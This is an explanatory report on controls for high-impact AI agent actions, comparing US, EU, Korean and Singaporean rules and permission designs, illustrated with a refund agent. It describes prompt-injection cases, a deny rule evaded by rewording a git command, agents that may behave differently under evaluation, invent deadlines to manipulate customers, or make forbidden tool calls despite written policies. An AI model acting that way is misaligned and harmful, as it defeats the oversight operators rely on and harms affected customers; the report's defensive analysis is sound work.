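# Controls for High-Impact AI Actions: Restrictions, Escalation, Complaints, Testing and Logs

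## What high-impact AI actions are and which controls apply to them

As well as answering questions, artificial intelligence (AI) systems now pay refunds, delete files, rank job applicants and decide benefit claims. A person may check every step or none. Most of their actions have little effect. A *high-impact action* is an action or decision by an AI system that significantly affects someone's rights, safety, money or access to services, or important systems and data.

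Organisations can control such actions in five main ways: testing a system before launch, restricting what it may do alone, escalating some decisions to a person with more authority, keeping logs, and giving the people affected a way to complain. These controls are older than AI. Companies already limited what a junior clerk could sign for, and public offices already heard appeals. But software acts too fast and too often for staff to follow each action, so an organisation has to decide in advance which actions need their attention.

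### Where two governments draw the line

In the US Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum to federal agencies, AI is high-impact when its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in any of six areas:

- civil rights, civil liberties and privacy
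- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure and public safety
- strategic assets, including high-value property and classified information

The Office also presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including patient diagnosis, decisions on benefit eligibility and screening for federal jobs. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must put that judgment in writing.

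Whether AI is a "principal basis" for a decision can depend on how staff use it. Suppose two caseworkers use the same software, which gives them a fraud score with each benefit claim. One reads the score, glances at the file and signs. The other works through the file and reaches a view before looking at the score. The AI is clearly a principal basis for the first caseworker's decisions and probably not for the second's, so an agency would have to know how its staff work to classify the system correctly. The Office says a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so putting a person at the end of the process doesn't by itself take a system out of the category.

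Under the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), organisations that deploy AI agents should estimate risk from the likelihood that something goes wrong and the severity if it does. The framework has no fixed class of high-impact uses. Severity rises with the scope of the agent's actions, such as whether it can change a database or only read it, and falls if its changes are easy to reverse. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings with one that sends emails to outsiders, which cannot be unsent. Severity also depends on how much error is tolerable in the field and on the agent's access to sensitive data. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, its exposure to outside systems and the complexity of its task.

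The two approaches can classify the same action differently. A model that scores job applicants is clearly high-impact under the American test. Under IMDA's approach, it seems low-risk in scope and reversibility because it changes no data and touches no outside system, so only its field of use counts towards stricter controls. A $30 refund may need human approval under IMDA's approach, which lists payments among irreversible actions, but the American test probably wouldn't cover it because few people would say $30 has a material effect on anyone.

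Whether an action is reversible depends on whose position you consider. A clerk can restore a wrongly stopped benefit in seconds, but the claimant may have missed the rent in the meantime. The American test is therefore the better guide to whether an action is high-impact, because it is based on the effect on people and important assets. IMDA's factors are more useful for then deciding how tightly to control the action.

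### Agents, their action-space and their autonomy

Some systems that take high-impact actions only produce a score or a recommendation, which other software or a person then acts on. Others are *agents*, AI systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal by using software tools. IMDA says there is no agreed exact definition of an agent, but most definitions include independent planning and action over multiple steps.

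Most current agents are built around a large language model, which is trained on text and produces text. The model receives a goal, its instructions and whatever it has in memory, and outputs the next step, such as a request to look up order 4471 in a database. Ordinary software outside the model carries out the request and feeds the result back, and the model outputs another step until the task ends. The model has no direct access to the database. Every action passes through a tool, where an organisation can check or refuse it.

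The tools therefore determine the agent's *action-space*, the set of actions it is technically able and permitted to take. The action-space may be limited to a sandbox, a sealed environment from which the agent can't affect any other system, or it may include the company's own databases or outside services such as a payment network. IMDA singles out computer-use agents, which operate a screen and browser as a person would. These agents don't need a separate tool for each task, and their action-space is roughly whatever a person could do at the same computer.

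Instructions don't limit what an agent is able to do. An agent told not to send mail can still send it if it has a tool for doing so. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the non-profit software security project OWASP, describes an assistant that a user wants to summarise incoming email. The developer chose an add-on that can also send messages. An attacker emails the user a text that tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. An add-on that could only read mail would have prevented the forwarding.

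*Autonomy* is the degree to which the agent decides when and how to act within that space. According to IMDA, it depends mainly on how much people are involved and on the instructions, which may set a fixed procedure or let the agent use its own judgment. IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement, which the last column applies to a customer-service agent.

| Level | When a person is involved | A refund agent at this level |
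|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | A person directs and approves every step | Drafts each refund for a clerk to enter |
| Agent and human collaborate | A person approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time | Looks up orders alone, waits for a clerk before paying |
| Agent operates, human approves | A person approves only critical steps or steps after a failure, such as a deletion or a payment above a set amount | Pays small refunds alone, waits on large ones |
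| Agent operates, human observes | Nobody approves anything during the task, though someone may audit it later | Pays and closes accounts alone |

An agent's action-space and autonomy vary separately. An agent that can only pay refunds under $20 may be fairly safe with nobody watching, while one with full control of a finance system is dangerous even if it must follow a strict procedure. Closer supervision lowers the estimated risk under IMDA's scheme but need not change the classification under the American memorandum. Which approach is more sensible depends on whether the human supervisor catches mistakes, which is an empirical question.

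### One refund agent and five controls

Suppose an online shop puts an agent on its customer-service chat. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds and close accounts that show signs of fraud. Microsoft's *Banking transaction dispute agent* is one commercial design of this kind. It offers a customer the available ways to resolve a claim or sends the refund to a supervisor for approval.

The shop first tests the agent on a copy of its systems. It checks the final reply and every step before it, including whether the agent opened the right order, called the refund tool with the right amount, and asked for approval where the shop's policy requires it. IMDA advises running such tests many times with small variations, because an agent may handle the same request differently on different runs. The shop should also check for bias, such as refusing customers with foreign names more often. Security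 testing covers attacks such as *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in material the system reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions. For example, a customer might hide an order to refund everything in the comment field of a return form. *Manipulation testing* checks how the agent itself influences people, for instance whether it talks customers out of refunds by inventing a deadline.

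Good tests can keep a faulty agent from launching if the testers thought of the right cases. They can't cover everything that real customers will type, so IMDA recommends a gradual launch with continued monitoring. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may change their behaviour while under evaluation. If they do, passing a test is weaker evidence that an agent will behave well after launch.

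Next the shop sets *restrictions*, which are limits on what the agent can do at all or without approval. Software outside the model enforces them. The payment system rejects any refund larger than the price paid, and the agent's login opens only the records of the customer in the chat. OWASP recommends having the receiving system check every request rather than relying on the model to judge what it may do. That way, the payment system refuses an excessive refund whether the model misread the order or followed a planted instruction. OWASP calls the underlying weakness "excessive agency", and SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that it ranks third in the project's 2026 list of risks.

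Restrictions don't prevent bad actions within the limits. An agent that is allowed to pay $50 can wrongly pay it a thousand times unless the shop also caps the number of payments per hour. A limit on actions also can't make the agent pay a refund that it wrongly refuses.

Restrictions can also weaken over time. The six agencies describe a hypothetical case, similar to the shop's, in which a company connects an outside scheduling component to its support agent and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on its old, stored permissions when it should check each request, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. None of these steps requires unusual technology.

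For actions that are permissible but serious, the shop uses *escalation*, which passes the decision to someone with more authority while the action waits. A $900 refund goes to a supervisor, as does every account closure. An *approval prompt* is slightly different because it asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs, but that person may not have more authority. For example, if a customer asks to close an account and the agent replies with a "confirm" button, the customer can approve the closure without a supervisor reviewing it. The six agencies want human approval for actions "where the cost of error is high" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive), such as system resets and the deletion of critical records.

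Escalation can stop a harmful action that the agent has permission to take, if the supervisor notices the harm. Supervisors get tired of alerts and are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking. IMDA expects this bias to get worse as agents become more capable and people get used to their being right. It suggests short, readable requests and regular audits of the approvals. An *automated reviewer*, a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks each proposed action, avoids the problem of fatigue but also makes errors.

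Restriction and escalation can both fail to prevent unfair results. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, IMDA said that an agent can follow the prescribed steps, stay within its authority and still produce such results. If the shop's agent approves refunds a little less readily for one group of customers, each decision may look defensible to a supervisor because the pattern shows only in the totals.

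Operators need logs to calculate totals. According to TechInformed, the six agencies want operators to record user prompts, tool calls, decisions and actions as well as inputs and outputs, and to hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it. OWASP says logging helps people notice damage earlier and limit it, but doesn't prevent it. People may still miss the damage when an attacker uses the agent's own login, because the log entries then look like normal business. The six agencies illustrate this with another invented case, in which an attacker approves payments through a purchasing agent and the records appear legitimate.

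Five months later, a customer tries to claim on a warranty and finds that the shop has closed her account. The AI agent had mistaken three returns in one week for fraud, and a supervisor had approved the closure along with forty others in one afternoon. Her remaining option is the *complaint procedure*, which lets a person affected by an AI action report it, have it reviewed and get it corrected.

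A good complaints procedure can restore her account and, if the shop reads complaints together, expose a fault that tests and supervisors missed. It can't give her back the five months, and it doesn't help customers who shopped elsewhere without complaining. It also depends on the logs. If the *retention period*, how long the shop must keep them, was three months, the reviewer has only her word and a closed account to go on.

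The six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice would have kept the shop out of this trouble. Two months later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended a more gradual approach, in which organisations begin with lower-risk uses and then widen the agent's autonomy and privileges. Under that approach, the agent would be allowed to close accounts only late in the sequence, if at all.

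### The user and the person affected

The story involves the shop's staff and a customer, and most of the controls serve only one of them. The staff chose the agent's tools, wrote its instructions and receive its requests for approval. They need to know what it can do and how it typically fails, and they need the power to stop it. The customer has very little control over the agent. She needs to know that an AI system was involved, what it decided and whom to ask for a review.

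IMDA makes a related distinction between people who build agents into their own work and people who only interact with one, such as customers of a service agent. It recommends training for the first group. The second group should be told at the outset that they are dealing with an agent, and should have a human to contact if they are dissatisfied with a decision. But both groups are users who know the agent is there. A job applicant rejected by a screening model may never have seen it, and one who never gets a call has no event to complain about. The Office of Management and Budget takes such cases into account, saying that risk can arise whether or not the people affected know how far AI influenced a decision, and even where a system "silently declines to take an action".

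The person who approves an action and the person it affects can also have different interests. A user who carelessly approves an agent's deletion of his own files suffers the loss himself, while a supervisor who carelessly approves the closure of someone else's account loses almost nothing. This is a reason not to treat the user's approval as a substitute for a review requested by the person affected. The memorandum requires agencies to offer such people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

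### What the evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether these controls work, and each supports different conclusions. Written rules show what an organisation must do or has promised to do, which may differ from what it does. Theoretical models can show when stopping to ask a person is worthwhile, given assumptions about how often the system and the person are wrong. Experiments can measure those error rates. Researchers plant harmful actions among harmless ones, then measure the *catch rate*, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops, and count the *false blocks*, the harmless actions stopped by mistake. However, the setting is artificial and participants have little at stake. Usage data come from people doing their real work, but usually nobody has independently checked which of their approvals were right. Compliance records often contain only what organisations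 report about themselves. Complaint records come from people who noticed a problem, knew where to take it and persisted, so if half of all appeals succeed, it doesn't follow that half of all decisions were wrong. An incident report can prove that a failure is possible and sometimes trace how it happened, but it can't show how often the failure occurs unless someone has also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

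## What laws, standards and company policies require

A private company that lets an AI agent pay refunds or close accounts faces few binding rules written for that situation. The American memorandum on high-impact AI binds only federal agencies, and Singapore's framework for agents is voluntary. The EU AI Act covers private companies, but lawmakers have postponed most of its duties on high-risk systems until December 2027. South Korea's AI law is in force, with a grace period on fines. Older laws on contracts, discrimination and data protection may still apply, and the firm that supplies the AI model usually adds its own conditions.

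### Seven practices for US federal agencies

Under memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget, an agency that uses high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks, with expected real-world outcomes in mind.
2. Complete a written impact assessment before deployment.
3. Monitor the system in use, with periodic human review where feasible, to catch harmful effects and changes in the system, its data or its setting.
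4. Train operators periodically, on the particular system they use, to interpret its output and act on it.
5. Provide human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let end users and the public comment on the system, where appropriate, and take their comments into account.

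The impact assessment has the most detailed requirements. The agency must compare the system's expected benefit with its existing process, summarise the data behind the system, describe possible effects on privacy and civil rights, add up the costs and set dates for reassessment. Someone inside the agency who took no part in the development reviews the assessment and sends comments to an official, who then signs to accept the risk. The reviewer has no veto.

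Agencies often buy AI from vendors who won't show them the code or the training data. The Office lets these agencies test the system either by sending it queries and looking at the answers, or by giving the vendor test cases and getting the results back. The first method is more trustworthy, since a vendor who has the test cases could tune the system to them.

The practices barely cover two of the five controls, restrictions and logs. Only the fail-safe limits what a system can do, and the practices don't explicitly require agencies to keep logs, only to develop "traceability" in monitoring where possible. This may be because the drafters mostly had in mind systems that give staff a score or a recommendation. An agency using an agent that acts through software tools would have to look elsewhere for guidance on restrictions.

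An agency can avoid some or all of the practices in two ways. First, its Chief AI Officer may waive a practice for a specific application after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and must report it to the Office within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver with its reasons, as far as law and government policy allow.

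The second exemption covers a pilot programme if it is limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer has certified it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The Office sets no maximum size or length, so a year-long trial on 5,000 benefit claimants might count as limited in a programme with millions of them. Claimants who wrongly lost money in that trial would be harmed as much as if they had lost it in the full programme.

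Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function. It must also have a plan for suspending a system that performs badly, and must stop using the system if it can't adequately reduce the risks. These duties are strong, but the agency itself usually decides whether it has met them. The Office notes that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who never got a human review would have to sue under some other law. The practices don't apply to intelligence agencies, and the memorandum doesn't cover AI within national security systems.

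### Laws in Europe and South Korea

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between *providers*, who develop a system and put it on the market, and *deployers*, who use it in their work. Most of its duties concern *high-risk* systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers uses listed in Annex III, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The second covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under the laws listed in Annex I.

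The European Commission's *Article 14*, the main rule on human control, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, "remain aware" of automation bias, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider can build such measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

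The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must resist attempts by outsiders to change its behaviour, including by tampering with its training data or feeding it inputs designed to cause mistakes. Prompt injection seems to fit this description, although the article doesn't name it. Other articles require the system to record events automatically and deployers to keep those logs.

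None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lawmakers gave as reasons that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and certify systems. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. Combined with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it gives these dates:

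| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, including one on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
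| Duties on high-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

An exception for older systems matters almost as much as the delay. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore buy a program in November 2027 to rank job applicants and use it for years without the duties applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

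According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise AI systems, and the Commission has until August 2027 to publish its final guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Publishing them at the deadline would leave companies about four months to act on them.

Lawmakers didn't postpone the chapter that contains the Act's provisions on complaints. Article 85 lets anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach complain to the national authority. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on an Annex III system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This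 right applies to every Annex III category except critical infrastructure.

Both articles have formally applied since August 2026, but a rejected job applicant probably can't use Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exception for older systems seems to be a further obstacle, because it limits the whole Act and not only the postponed chapter. A deployer may also be unable to explain a system it bought from someone else. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers at agentliability-eu.pages.dev, advises them to include a right to the necessary information in the purchase contract, before the first complaint arrives.

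Neither article entitles a person to a new decision. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, comes closer by giving people the right to human intervention, and to contest the outcome, when a decision with legal or similarly significant effects rests solely on automated processing. But if an official signs off on each recommendation with some real scrutiny, the decision may not count as "solely" automated, and these rights may no longer apply.

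South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, uses the term "high-impact AI" for systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, including health care, energy, hiring and loan screening. A company must check in advance whether its system falls into this class and can ask the ministry for a ruling. If it does, the company must have plans for managing risks, protecting users and explaining results as far as is technically feasible. It must also assign people to supervise the system and keep documents showing what the company did. Fines are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which would hardly deter a large bank. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

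### Limits and checkpoints for agents

Singapore's governance framework covers AI agents in more detail. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Version 1.5 followed in May, with an update in June. The framework belongs to a series of guidelines that Conventus Law describes as non-binding in *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

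According to IMDA, an organisation should first weigh the risks of a proposed use against its benefits, since a fixed, rule-based process suits some tasks better than an agent. It should then give the agent only the tools and data that the task requires. For example, a coding assistant that already has the latest software documentation may not need web search. Organisations should prefer software-enforced limits to instructions in the agent's prompt. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that someone is accountable for what it does. An agent also shouldn't have more authority than the person it acts for. Otherwise, a junior clerk could ask an agent to open files that the clerk isn't allowed to see.

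Within those limits, IMDA wants human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in health care or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, payments and messages
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that the user has chosen to check, such as purchases above a certain price

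The third kind is the hardest to build. A programmer can write a rule that stops every payment over $500, but catching unusual behaviour requires data on normal behaviour, and there is little of it in an agent's first week. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if the approver is unreachable or no approval policy covers the action.

IMDA includes an account from Dayos, a software company that sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent acts. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

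The tiers sensibly reserve human attention for serious cases, but the lowest one may be too lenient. Dayos treats everything in it as fully reversible and audits a sample every two weeks. An administrator can withdraw access from someone who shouldn't have had it, but that person will still know what they read, and an impostor who gets a password reset can do a lot of harm in two weeks.

IMDA also recommends testing these controls before launch. As in the refund example, testers should check every step as well as the result. If several agents work together, the organisation should test them separately and as a group, since a fault in one can spread to others. In one of IMDA's cases, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether a property company's system enforced its limits on data access. The testers logged in to accounts with restricted access, asked increasingly indirect questions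 about other parts of the business, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users. An organisation could test the refund agent from the first section in the same way, by trying to get it to reveal another customer's orders.

China's May 2026 opinions on agents, which are policy documents and not statutes, divide decisions into those reserved to the user, those that need authorisation, and those that the agent may make autonomously. The first group is the most distinctive. With an approval prompt, the agent proposes a decision and the user accepts or refuses it, whereas a reserved decision stays with the user from the start. This could reduce automation bias, because a person who has to choose between three medical treatments can't simply click "yes". It is hard to decide which decisions to reserve, and a long list would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

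Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which covers the company's own models, places human control above capability, autonomy and completing the task, according to "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (THE Journal, September 2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must let a task fail if the only way to complete it is to get around the rules. At the time of the report, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

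IMDA wants software around the model to make forbidden actions impossible, while Microsoft wants a model that won't attempt them. External limits work even if training failed, and a well-trained model may hold back from a harmful action that nobody thought to block. But external limits should come first for high-impact actions, because an organisation can check them by trying to break them, and it's much harder to establish how a model will behave in a situation that no one has tested.

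### Terms of use and certificates

Companies that sell access to AI models also set conditions for high-stakes uses. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, housing, credit, insurance, medicine, law and essential government services. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 has a similar list. When customers use Anthropic's models for advice or decisions in those areas, a qualified professional must review the output before it is final, and the customer must disclose that AI was involved. These conditions apply to consumer services, not to dealings between businesses.

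Anthropic's condition is stricter about who does the review, since in principle anyone could do the review OpenAI requires. Neither policy specifies how thorough the review must be. These terms are part of the supplier's contract with its customer, and the supplier can cut off a customer who breaks them. A tenant turned down by an automated screening service isn't a party to that contract. She probably won't know which model the service uses, and the supplier may be unable to see whether anyone reviewed her case.

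ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation assesses its own risks, compares its controls with a reference list in the standard, and explains in writing why it adopted or left out each one. The list includes testing, recording events while a system is in use, and giving outsiders a way to report harmful effects. An accredited outside auditor can then certify the result. Two companies with the same certificate may have quite different controls, because each chose its own. A customer can reasonably conclude that a certified company has a process for managing AI, but not that its agent is safe to trust with payments.

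### The documents control by control

The table compares the main documents. A dash means that the provisions on high-stakes uses contain no specific duty.

| Document | Testing | Restrictions | Escalation and oversight | Logs | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21 (binding on US agencies) | Before launch and in use | Fail-safe where practicable | "Suitable" human oversight | Traceability where possible | Human review and appeal, when appropriate |
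| EU AI Act (binding; high-risk duties postponed) | Accuracy, robustness and security | Ability to halt the system | People able to override it | Automatic records | Complaint to an authority; explanation |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (binding; grace period on fines) | Plan for managing risks | – | Human supervision | Documents on measures taken | Explanation where feasible |
| IMDA (voluntary) | Whole tasks, repeatedly | Minimum access, enforced by software | Four kinds of checkpoint | High-risk activity first; no deletion of failures | Human contact |
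| OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies (binding by contract) | – | No unreviewed high-stakes use | Human review | – | – |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary; certifiable) | Checks the organisation defines | Chosen by the organisation | Chosen by the organisation | Records while in use | Way to report harm |

All the documents give people some role in serious decisions, and nearly all call for checks before launch. The binding documents are weakest on restrictions. The most specific advice on what an agent should be unable to do comes from Singapore's guidance, which is voluntary. Complaint rights also vary more than the short entries in the table suggest. An American claimant may be able to have the decision reconsidered, while Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles a European claimant only to an explanation.

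### Undefined terms and untested duties

The binding documents state their most important requirements in flexible terms. American agencies must offer appeals "when appropriate" and oversight that is "suitable". Article 14 of the European Commission's text requires providers to enable human oversight "as appropriate and proportionate". Such wording is reasonable because the same rule has to work for a hospital, a border post and a benefits office, and no fixed review time per case would suit all three.

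But vague wording also makes a breach hard to prove. In the earlier example, a supervisor approved the closure of a customer's account along with forty others in one afternoon. The shop could say that a trained person with the power to refuse had looked at every closure, and an inspector would have trouble showing that this oversight was unsuitable. The biometric rule is easier to enforce because an inspector can check whether two people confirmed the match, although the second person may simply have trusted the first.

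A more useful definition would be based on results. For example, a regulator could require reviewers to catch 90% of the wrong decisions planted among their ordinary cases. The American memorandum, Article 14 and Singapore's framework set no such minimum, so an organisation can follow them carefully without finding out whether its reviewers notice mistakes.

A written duty isn't evidence that a control works. A provider could satisfy much of the AI Act's duty on automation bias with an on-screen warning and a page in the manual, but users who have read both may still accept whatever the system proposes. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer largely controls the context. For example, if a manager expects forty decisions an hour, a reviewer has only ninety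 seconds for each, even if they are fully aware of automation bias.

IMDA comes closest to asking for evidence that human review works. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, because few rejections and quick answers may indicate rubber-stamping. Both figures are easy to collect but ambiguous. A reviewer who rejects one action in 200 may be careless, or may be supervising an agent that makes one mistake in 200. To tell the two apart, the organisation has to know which actions were wrong. It can independently recheck a sample, or plant mistakes and count how many the reviewer stops.

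## Deciding when an AI system may act, must ask or is blocked

Someone has to decide what an agent can access or change, and when it must ask, before any request reaches a reviewer. UT Austin's teaching slides on agent permissions treat these as separate settings. The limits on access and changes should hold even if the agent misunderstands its task, while the rule on when to ask determines how many requests people receive. Tight limits make that rule simpler, because an agent that can't delete anything never has to ask about deletions.

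### Ways to narrow the action-space

The simplest restriction is to remove a tool. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a rule that blocks a whole tool removes it from the text the model receives, so the model has no such tool to request. Anthropic's documentation also describes narrower rules that leave the tool in place but block particular uses, such as commands that delete files.

The table applies this and five other restrictions to the online shop's refund agent.

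| Restriction | Example for the refund agent | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool | No tool for changing bank details | Misuse of the remaining tools |
| Read-only access | Can look up orders but not edit them | Telling one customer about another's order |
| Allowlist (a list of what is permitted) | Refunds only to the card that paid | A wrong refund to the right card |
| Spending and rate caps | $50 per refund, 20 refunds an hour | $1,000 an hour in wrong refunds |
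| Sandbox | Runs its own code with no network access | Harm through the tools outside the sandbox |
| Fixed refusal | No refund above the price paid | A wrong refund below that price |

Organisations combine restrictions because each one leaves a gap. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nesting them, with a sandbox around the running program and then limits on files, network access, request rates and spending. Each layer also stops the agent from doing something useful, so the aim is to find the tightest set that still lets it finish its work.

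Allowlists are usually safer than lists of forbidden actions, because nobody can list every way of doing harm. In Claude Code, for example, a rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared server, doesn't match "git -C . push", which has the same effect. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends a sandbox for limits that have to hold.

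A sandbox also has gaps. According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, the operating system enforces the sandbox on typed commands, however they are worded, and on every process they start. But the sandbox doesn't cover the agent's built-in tool for reading files, which only the permission rules control. An administrator who wants to keep a folder of salaries private therefore needs both the sandbox and permission rules.

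### Why the model doesn't enforce its own limits

Limits written only into the agent's instructions are not enough, as Joshi (2026) explains in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*. A harness is the program around a model that runs the tools the model requests, and Joshi treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". If the model also checks its own requests, one misreading or planted instruction can corrupt both the request and the check.

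Putting written rules in an agent's prompt reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. In the tests in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in over 98% of risky episodes without a policy and in about 15% with the policy in its prompt. A 15% error rate would still be unacceptable for a rule against paying strangers. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding the organisation's rules to the prompt reduced violations from 286 of 300 risky cases to 122 (about 41%). The models in those experiments also lacked facts they needed to apply the rules, so the remaining violations weren't simply disobedience. An external check could look up those facts.

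The effect of a written rule also varies between models. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested two models with the same policy for responding to security incidents. Violations fell slightly with GPT-5.2 and rose sharply with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fixed rules in ordinary software reduced the risk without reducing how much of the task the models completed. An organisation that relies on instructions would have to retest them whenever it changes models.

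*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls instructions of this kind "Pretty Please" requests and recommends hard enforcement for any rule that has a concrete definition. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out that an attacker can't use persuasion to get around a rule enforced by ordinary software, because the rule sits outside the text that the model processes. The project's software also *fails closed*, meaning that it blocks the action if the checking program breaks down. In the project's field tests, however, strict rules also interfered with legitimate work.

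A check outside the model can still miss violations if another model performs it. A guard model trained for *AgentPolicyForge* let through about 8% of the violations. Some rules also have no concrete definition. A program can refuse a refund above $50, but it can't easily identify an unfair one. For such rules, the only options are instructions, automated reviewers and people.

### Deny, allow, then ask

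Once the limits exist, software checks each proposed action against them in a fixed order. In the usual order, which Huang and Zhou describe, deny rules come first and block dangerous actions unconditionally. Allow rules then let low-risk actions run without human approval. Any action that matches neither kind of rule goes to a person to decide. Docker, which makes tools for running software in isolated containers, uses the same order for its agents.

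Claude Code also checks deny rules first, but then applies ask rules before allow rules. Suppose the shop allows all refunds under $50 but requires a person to approve any refund to a customer with three recent returns. A $30 refund to such a customer matches both rules. Under Docker's order the agent pays it without asking, while under Claude Code's a clerk gets a prompt first. Claude Code's order is safer when different people write the rules, because nobody can cancel a colleague's ask rule by adding a broad allow rule, but it produces more prompts. Organisations can also add their own checking programs to Claude Code, which Anthropic says run before the rules. These programs can refuse an action, but their approval doesn't override a deny or ask rule.

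Some actions are harmless or harmful depending on what came before. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) separates actions that are always forbidden, such as deleting a live database, from those that depend on context. Deleting records looks dangerous but may be acceptable if the user asked the agent to clear out test data. If the context is unclear, the software should suspend the action and wait for more information.

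None of these checks helps if the agent leaves out a required step. It might close an account without verifying the customer's identity, and the closure would look normal. To prevent this, *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns each policy into a map of required steps and uses a second model to keep the agent to those steps. In simulated airline, retail and telecom services, the average share of tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%. For the most serious steps, a fixed rule is simpler. The shop's system can refuse to close an account when no identity check is on record.

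### Which actions should go to a person

Someone has to choose which actions to escalate among those that no rule forbids. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a rule that escalates an action if the agent's confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds a limit.

An action's reversibility is easy to misjudge. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for a true undo: there is a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent acting can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A deleted email to a customer fails the last condition, even if there is a backup.

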